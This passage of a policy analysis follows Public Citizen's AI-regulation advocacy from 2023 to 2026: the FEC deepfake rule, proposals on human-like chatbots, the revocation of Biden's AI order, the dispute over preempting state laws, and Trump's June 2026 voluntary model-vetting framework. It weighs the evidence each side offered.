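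Cooksey also cited the technology companies' voluntary work on watermarks and detection tools as evidence that the private sector was willing to lead. Critics of the July commitments had feared that officials would use self-regulation this way, as an argument against binding rules. This argument probably did not decide the outcome, since he considered the lack of legal authority a sufficient reason by itself.

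In Public Citizen's *FEC Inaction Betrays its Mission, Leaves Elections Vulnerable*, Weissman called the result "a compromised position" and Gilbert said reaffirming the existing law was "not action". In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), who had supported the interpretive rule, disagreed. They said it provided the clarity people had sought, though they called it a small piece of the puzzle and hoped Congress would do more. They noted that over a dozen states had passed laws on AI in campaign advertising that year. Ellen Weintraub, the commission's Democratic vice chair, thought the commission could have issued a rule before the election if it had moved faster.

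### Rules for human-like chatbots

Public Citizen made much more detailed demands in *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report that Claypool wrote in September 2023. Claypool worried about chatbots that pass for human, but also about their effect on people who know they are talking to a machine. In the 1960s, MIT professor Joseph Weizenbaum found that users quickly formed a relationship with Eliza, a very simple chatbot. Claypool argued that companies now encourage this with features such as emotional language, human-like voices and the word "I", because users who trust a product spend more time and money on it. The companies could remove these features. *Human-Like A.I. Is Deceptive and Dangerous*, the press release for the report, suggested, for example, that a chatbot could call itself "this model".

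Most of the evidence is individual cases. When Replika, a companion app, disabled intimate conversations in early 2023, its users were so distressed that a user forum posted links to a suicide hotline. A Belgian father of two killed himself after several weeks of conversations with a chatbot that professed love and jealousy. These cases show that attachment to a chatbot can be strong and sometimes dangerous, but they don't show how common this is. The report also includes a study of 1,205 users of Wysa, a mental health chatbot, in which 7% sent messages that treated it as a person. In another experiment it describes, people who wrote essays with help from a slanted AI system were twice as likely to argue for the system's side. This experiment is good evidence that AI can persuade people, but it doesn't show that a human-like manner was the reason.

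Claypool made ten recommendations. They include bans on:

- AI that poses as a person in commercial transactions;
- human-like AI that markets to children under 18 or collects their data;
- AI that exploits depression, grief or other psychological vulnerabilities.

He also wanted companies to pass strict safety tests before releasing a product that imitates a social relationship. Health chatbots would need approval from the Food and Drug Administration or a tougher new system, and the worst offenders could lose the right to develop AI. Weissman thought he saw that kind of testing duty in Biden's order a month later.

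Claypool considered California's 2019 bot disclosure law too weak because people who know they are talking to a machine can still become entangled with it. The same reasoning casts some doubt on his own call for repeated reminders, but not on the proposed bans.

Biden's order set up work on the safety of AI in health care but did not take up these ideas or mention human-like design. Public Citizen returned to the subject in *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), this time with a model state law to protect children.

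### The Senate's AI plan

The group's appeal to Congress was broader and vaguer. Before the Senate's AI working group published its plan in May 2024, Public Citizen wrote to Schumer and Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Center for American Progress, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Public Knowledge. In Public Citizen's *Joint Letter to Sen. Schumer and Sen. Rounds on AI Guardrails*, the five groups asked for legislation with "clear and enforceable guidelines" for developing and using AI. They also asked for protections for civil rights, elections and workers, including the ability to bargain collectively over AI. Gilbert said in Public Citizen's *Five Leading Consumer, Workers' Rights and Tech Groups Call for Comprehensive Guardrails* that unchecked AI posed "an existential threat to consumers, workers, and our democracy".

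The letter does not name a bill, an enforcing agency or a penalty. Coalitions often settle for general language that every member can sign, but Public Citizen's own recommendations had been far more specific and even included the size of a new agency's staff.

The senators published their roadmap on 15 May. In Public Citizen's *Senate AI Roadmap Identifies Critical Threats. Now, Congress Must Act*, Weissman said it highlighted the issues well but, with few exceptions, endorsed no specific solutions or legislation. His criticism was fair, though the coalition's letter had much the same fault. According to Lawfare, Schumer told critics that the roadmap was meant to inform the Senate's committees, which he expected to produce bipartisan bills that could pass by the end of the year.

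Weissman thought the best immediate chance was a bipartisan bill on political deepfakes, which the Senate Rules Committee was about to approve. He warned that the vote must not be "theatrical". The committee approved a series of bipartisan bills on AI in elections, but in September Lindenbaum and Broussard were still hoping Congress would advance them. In 2026, nearly two years after the roadmap, labor and progressive groups complained that the Senate had "yet to consider comprehensive legislation", according to HR Dive.

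## The 2025 revocation and Public Citizen's demands since

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with many of Biden's other orders. On 23 January he signed an order on AI directing officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American dominance in AI. It also gave them about six months to write an AI action plan.

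### What ended and what survived

The revocation immediately ended the main legal duty on companies, which required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. Agencies no longer had to finish the work Biden had assigned them.

But most of that work was already done. According to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Biden administration had reported at the end of 2024 that agencies had met all their goals except a few due in 2025. Two Office of Management and Budget memos, on how agencies use and buy AI, were still in place. In his second order, Trump directed the office to revise them. The revised versions, issued in April 2025, kept the chief AI officers and some safeguards for high-impact uses, so part of Biden's policy on the government's own AI remained after his order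 was revoked.

Trump did not withdraw the companies' voluntary commitments, so they remained in place after the reporting duty ended, even though only the duty had been legally binding. That is little evidence that pledges are strong, since a president has little reason to cancel promises that companies can ignore.

In October 2023, Weissman said that White House measures were no substitute for regulations and statutes, and the revocation later supported his view. He did not make that point in January 2025, and he asked nothing of Congress in his statement that month. Public Citizen made the point in a September 2025 letter to a Senate subcommittee, warning that leaving AI policy to the executive alone would bring "policy whiplash, litigation, and uncertainty".

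### Profit or innovation

In Public Citizen's January statement, *Trump Revokes Biden's EO on AI, Increasing Risk to Americans*, Weissman said the "tech libertarian extremists" around Trump wanted to eliminate AI regulation "not to speed innovation but to boost profits". He said Biden's order had aimed to make AI better as well as safer, and that "smart regulation" and public investment promote innovation. He called the rollback a giant handout to Trump's "new techbro friends" at everyone else's expense.

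The White House, by contrast, said in its fact sheet on the second order that Biden's order had placed unnecessary burdens on companies, and that these burdens would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership in technology.

Neither the White House nor Weissman offered evidence, such as a product that the order had delayed or improved. Both wrote as if the order had been a heavy burden on companies, but it had only required a few developers to file reports and had not restricted what they released. Removing that requirement could hardly have increased innovation or profits much. Both could have argued more convincingly that the revocation changed what companies expected. Developers who had feared that voluntary guidelines would become mandatory could now stop worrying, which the White House would call a gain for innovation and Weissman would call a handout.

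To show that the order slowed innovation, the White House would need to know how much developers spent on reporting, and whether any delayed a model or kept it small to stay under the threshold. To support his view, Weissman would need cases in which the order's tests or guidelines revealed a fault or made customers more willing to buy. Comparing investment before and after the revocation would reveal very little about the order's effect, because the order lasted less than 15 months and the industry was growing fast throughout.

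The claim about motive needs different evidence, some of which Weissman later supplied. In Public Citizen's December 2025 statement *Trump Grants His Greedy Big Tech Buddies' Christmas Wish*, he said that Big Tech had spent at least $1.1 billion on campaign contributions and lobbying during and since the last election cycle. He added that the companies had given money for Trump's inauguration and his White House ballroom, and that an AI investor was running the administration's AI policy. In testimony to a House committee, *From Principles to Policy* (2025), the group's technology advocate J.B. Branch put the industry's political spending at more than $764.5 million over 2024 and 2025, nearly half of it from Elon Musk.

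These sums are a good reason to suspect the administration's motives, but they do not show that the companies bought the revocation. Trump had promised it during the campaign (Frazier, 2025, *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*), and the Republican platform called for faster AI development, though officials can want both faster innovation and richer donors.

### The Action Plan and the cost to the public

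The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Public Citizen responded in *Trump's AI Action Plan Serves Big Tech, Not the American People* that the plan revoked Biden's order, which had in fact ended six months earlier. It also said that the plan conditioned federal funding on states "scrapping their consumer AI protections". The September letter described the plan more carefully, saying it suggested that the government could withhold funds from states with "burdensome" AI laws.

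Weissman repeated that regulation "facilitates innovation", again without giving an example. But the claim about a handout now had some substance. Branch said households would pay higher electricity bills to subsidize discounted power for data centers. Gilbert objected that the administration was clearing the way for new centers without environmental review or local input. In September the group reported that PJM, which operates the country's largest electricity grid, was warning of tight capacity, and that bills were rising by 20% or more in some areas with many new data centers.

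Anyone can check this claim against utility bills, which they couldn't do with the January version. But it is about data centers and doesn't show that the public paid anything for the end of Biden's order. Whether households pay for a data center's power also depends on how regulators divide the cost of new plants and lines, so Public Citizen asked Congress to require "cost-causation principles", under which whoever causes a cost must pay it.

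The group also joined more than 90 organizations in a rival "People's AI Action Plan", which the AI Now Institute announced shortly before the official one. Branch called for "rules and accountability" in a comment for the launch.

### Company valuations as evidence

In its dispute with Congress over state laws, Public Citizen (2025) argued to a House subcommittee in May that AI companies were booming under existing state rules. It cited valuations of $300 billion for OpenAI, $61.5 billion for Anthropic and $14 billion for Perplexity, a search company. In the September letter, it gave higher figures of more than $500 billion, $183 billion and $20 billion, and concluded that "regulation has not been a barrier to growth".

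The figures are a fair response to the claim that state laws were crippling the industry. But they can't rule out that the industry would have grown faster without those laws, and they are even weaker support for Weissman's claim that regulation promotes innovation. Large firms can also afford lawyers, so their valuations are a poor measure of how the laws affected start-ups that gave up or never began.

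Many of the laws barely affected these companies. Most of the examples in the May statement dealt with particular uses such as deepfakes, cloned voices and medical decisions. The broadest law, Colorado's AI Act, had not yet taken effect. Investors may also have expected the federal government to block such laws. In December, Branch told the House committee that evidence of an AI investment bubble was mounting. If he was right, high valuations are poor evidence that the industry was healthy.

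The September letter does suggest that predictable, enforceable rules might help innovation by building public trust. That is plausible, since a hospital may be more willing to buy a diagnostic tool that has passed an independent audit, but the letter gives no example. Branch claimed in December that the lack of early guardrails "does not accelerate progress", and cited railroads, pharmaceuticals and social media. Social media is an awkward example for him because American platforms grew enormously with few rules, and the harms he describes were a consequence of that growth more than an obstacle to it.

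The May statement also dismissed the "AI arms race" with China as a manufactured rivalry that politicians use to silence dissent. Two years earlier, Weissman's email to supporters had complained of an arms race and named three Chinese companies as participants. Both positions could hold if companies are racing for money while governments exaggerate the national stakes, but the group did not explain the change. It also said there was no evidence that consumer protection and competitiveness are mutually exclusive, though most opponents were making the narrower argument that some rules would reduce the United States' lead.

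### The turn to the states

With little prospect of binding rules from the White House or Congress, Public Citizen focused much of its effort on state legislatures and on stopping Congress from overriding them. In spring 2025, congressional Republicans used a budget bill to propose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In late June, senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz cut it to five years and added exceptions for laws protecting children and artists, among others. "This new language fixes nothing," Branch said in Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025). On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

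Public Citizen has since cited that vote as proof that the public and both parties reject preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. That measure had collapsed, but the vote probably overstates opposition to preemption, because Cruz himself voted with the majority and said in September that the idea was "not at all dead". Branch also cited a Gallup poll in which 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, though someone who wants a single federal law could have given the same answer.

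The group meanwhile wrote model laws for states to adopt. *Trump Administration's Reckless AI Agenda* (Beller, Branch and colleagues, July 2025) describes three: one on deceptive deepfakes in elections, one on sexual deepfakes made without consent, and one requiring companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Public Citizen added model laws on the use of AI in health coverage decisions that August and, in October, on chatbots that manipulate children.

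Beller and colleagues write that by July 2025, 28 states had enacted election deepfake laws and 45 had some form of regulation on intimate deepfakes. They credit the second figure to the group's work with legislators, which is hard to verify because many others were campaigning for the same laws. That figure may also be based on a loose definition, because the September letter says only that two-thirds of states ban deepfake pornography.

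Even so, these statutes are the closest Public Citizen has come to getting what it wanted in 2023, since companies or individuals who break them can face penalties. But they are much narrower than its 2023 proposals. A ban on election deepfakes doesn't regulate how a company tests a new model, and Claypool had judged measures like the chatbot disclosure law too weak two years earlier.

### Whether a president can override state law

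The moratorium's supporters next tried to put similar language into the annual defense bill and failed again. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws. A day earlier, when only a leaked draft of the order was public, Branch had told the House committee that the three attempts formed a single strategy.

Weissman called the order "mostly bluster" and said that "the President cannot unilaterally preempt state law". He was right about the law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, and a regulation that Congress has authorized can do the same, but a president's instruction to agencies cannot. The law firm Baker Botts also concludes in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) that the order does not itself preempt any state law.

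The order instead pressures states through lawsuits and conditions on federal grants, as Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reported. The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to bring the suits. The administration argues, among other things, that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) quotes John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, who replied by citing a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld California's restrictions on pork sales even though they affected farmers in other states. In *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), Ropes & Gray, another law firm, also expected the administration's theories to face significant obstacles.

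Weissman expected opponents to challenge the order in court and defeat it. Web searches turn up no ruling on the order itself. The closest case is in Colorado, where the Justice Department asked on 24 April 2026 to join a private lawsuit against the state's AI Act. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, this was the government's first legal action against a state AI law under the order. Three days later the court suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request, without ruling on whether the law was valid. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed the law by July.

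By early September 2026, a federal judge had refused to let Musk's company xAI block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes sexualized images of real people. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes the judge as finding that the balance of equities "weighs heavily in favor of the state". The ruling is encouraging for the intimate deepfake laws that Public Citizen promotes, where the harm to victims is plain, but it is a weaker guide to how a court would treat a law on training or auditing models.

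Weissman's word "bluster" now looks partly right. Colorado had already postponed its law once before Trump signed the order, so federal pressure may not explain the repeal, but it shows that a state can back down before any court rules. Six months after the order, other states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois passed the first state requirement for yearly independent audits of the most advanced models, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report, July 2026 Edition* (2026). Independent audits had been among Public Citizen's demands to Congress.

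### What the group asked of Congress

That list changed somewhat during 2025. In May the group asked for labels and watermarks on AI-generated content, a ban on surveillance-based advertising, and protections against discrimination. It also wanted workers to have the right to bargain over automation, and companies to undergo independent audits and disclose their training data. In July, Beller and colleagues added product liability for AI systems, stronger antitrust enforcement and a requirement for human control of autonomous weapons. By September, after lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots, the group was asking for safety testing before release, crisis protocols and parental controls for AI companions.

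None of the three lists includes the two boldest proposals of 2023, the moratorium on new generative AI and the new federal agency. Beller and colleagues do say that AI products should have to be proven safe before release, as cars and medicines must be. That would mean a great deal of regulation if Congress applied it to every model. The September letter asks for testing before release only for companions.

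Throughout, Public Citizen insisted that federal law should be a floor, with Congress setting minimum protections for the whole country and states free to add stronger ones. Branch told the House committee that Republicans wanted a ceiling, which would stop states from going further. A floor would let states respond to new harms while Congress is deadlocked. But companies would still face up to 50 sets of additional rules, so they would get little of the uniformity they want from a federal law and have little reason to support one.

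In May 2025, Public Citizen dismissed the idea of trading state laws for a federal one. "There is no bill," its statement said. "There is no timeline. There is no plan." By June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) announced that more than 130 groups had asked congressional leaders to reject it.

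In 2025, Public Citizen told Congress to reject any proposal that preempts stronger state laws, which would rule out this bill. The bill is still a harder case than the moratorium because it contains binding federal duties of the kind the group has wanted since 2023. Its ban on state laws about developing models might also leave many laws on deepfakes and chatbots alone, though it would block laws like the one in Illinois.

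### The June 2026 framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump partly reversed himself on safety reviews by signing an order that creates a framework for developers to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, so it can check for national security threats. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he had postponed an earlier ceremony less than two weeks before, over concerns that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order encourages companies to take part but does not require it, and states that it is not intended to create mandatory licensing.

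Trump's framework resembles the mandatory requirement he revoked less closely than PPC Land, a marketing news site, claims in *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Biden's order required companies to report their test results but did not have the government examine models before release. Trump's framework lets the government look more closely than Biden's order did, but only if the company agrees. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) made roughly the criticism one would expect from Public Citizen, that the order creates the basic structure of a workable system but fails to make it mandatory.

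Web searches turn up no Public Citizen statement on the June order, but the group did comment on voluntary safeguards in general that year. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about safety, Branch said in Public Citizen's *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch After Dire Warnings* that "the only protections the U.S. has in place are completely voluntary". This is literally wrong, because Public Citizen had helped to pass state laws. He probably meant federal safeguards, since he also complained that there was no comprehensive federal regulation and no agency able to investigate serious AI incidents. He added that calls for companies to pause voluntarily were not enough.

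Branch made his best argument in reply to a letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks and asked for more government investment. He argued in Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* that if the threat calls for urgent government action, the companies behind it should also face "binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability". He accused them of lobbying against such rules while asking for help. A company could reply that it opposes particular bills, not regulation in general, but it would then have to say which binding rules it would accept.

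The White House published the 2023 pledges, so researchers could at least compare them with what companies did. They could not do the same with the June framework, which the administration had still not released three months after the June order. On 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to make it public in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).
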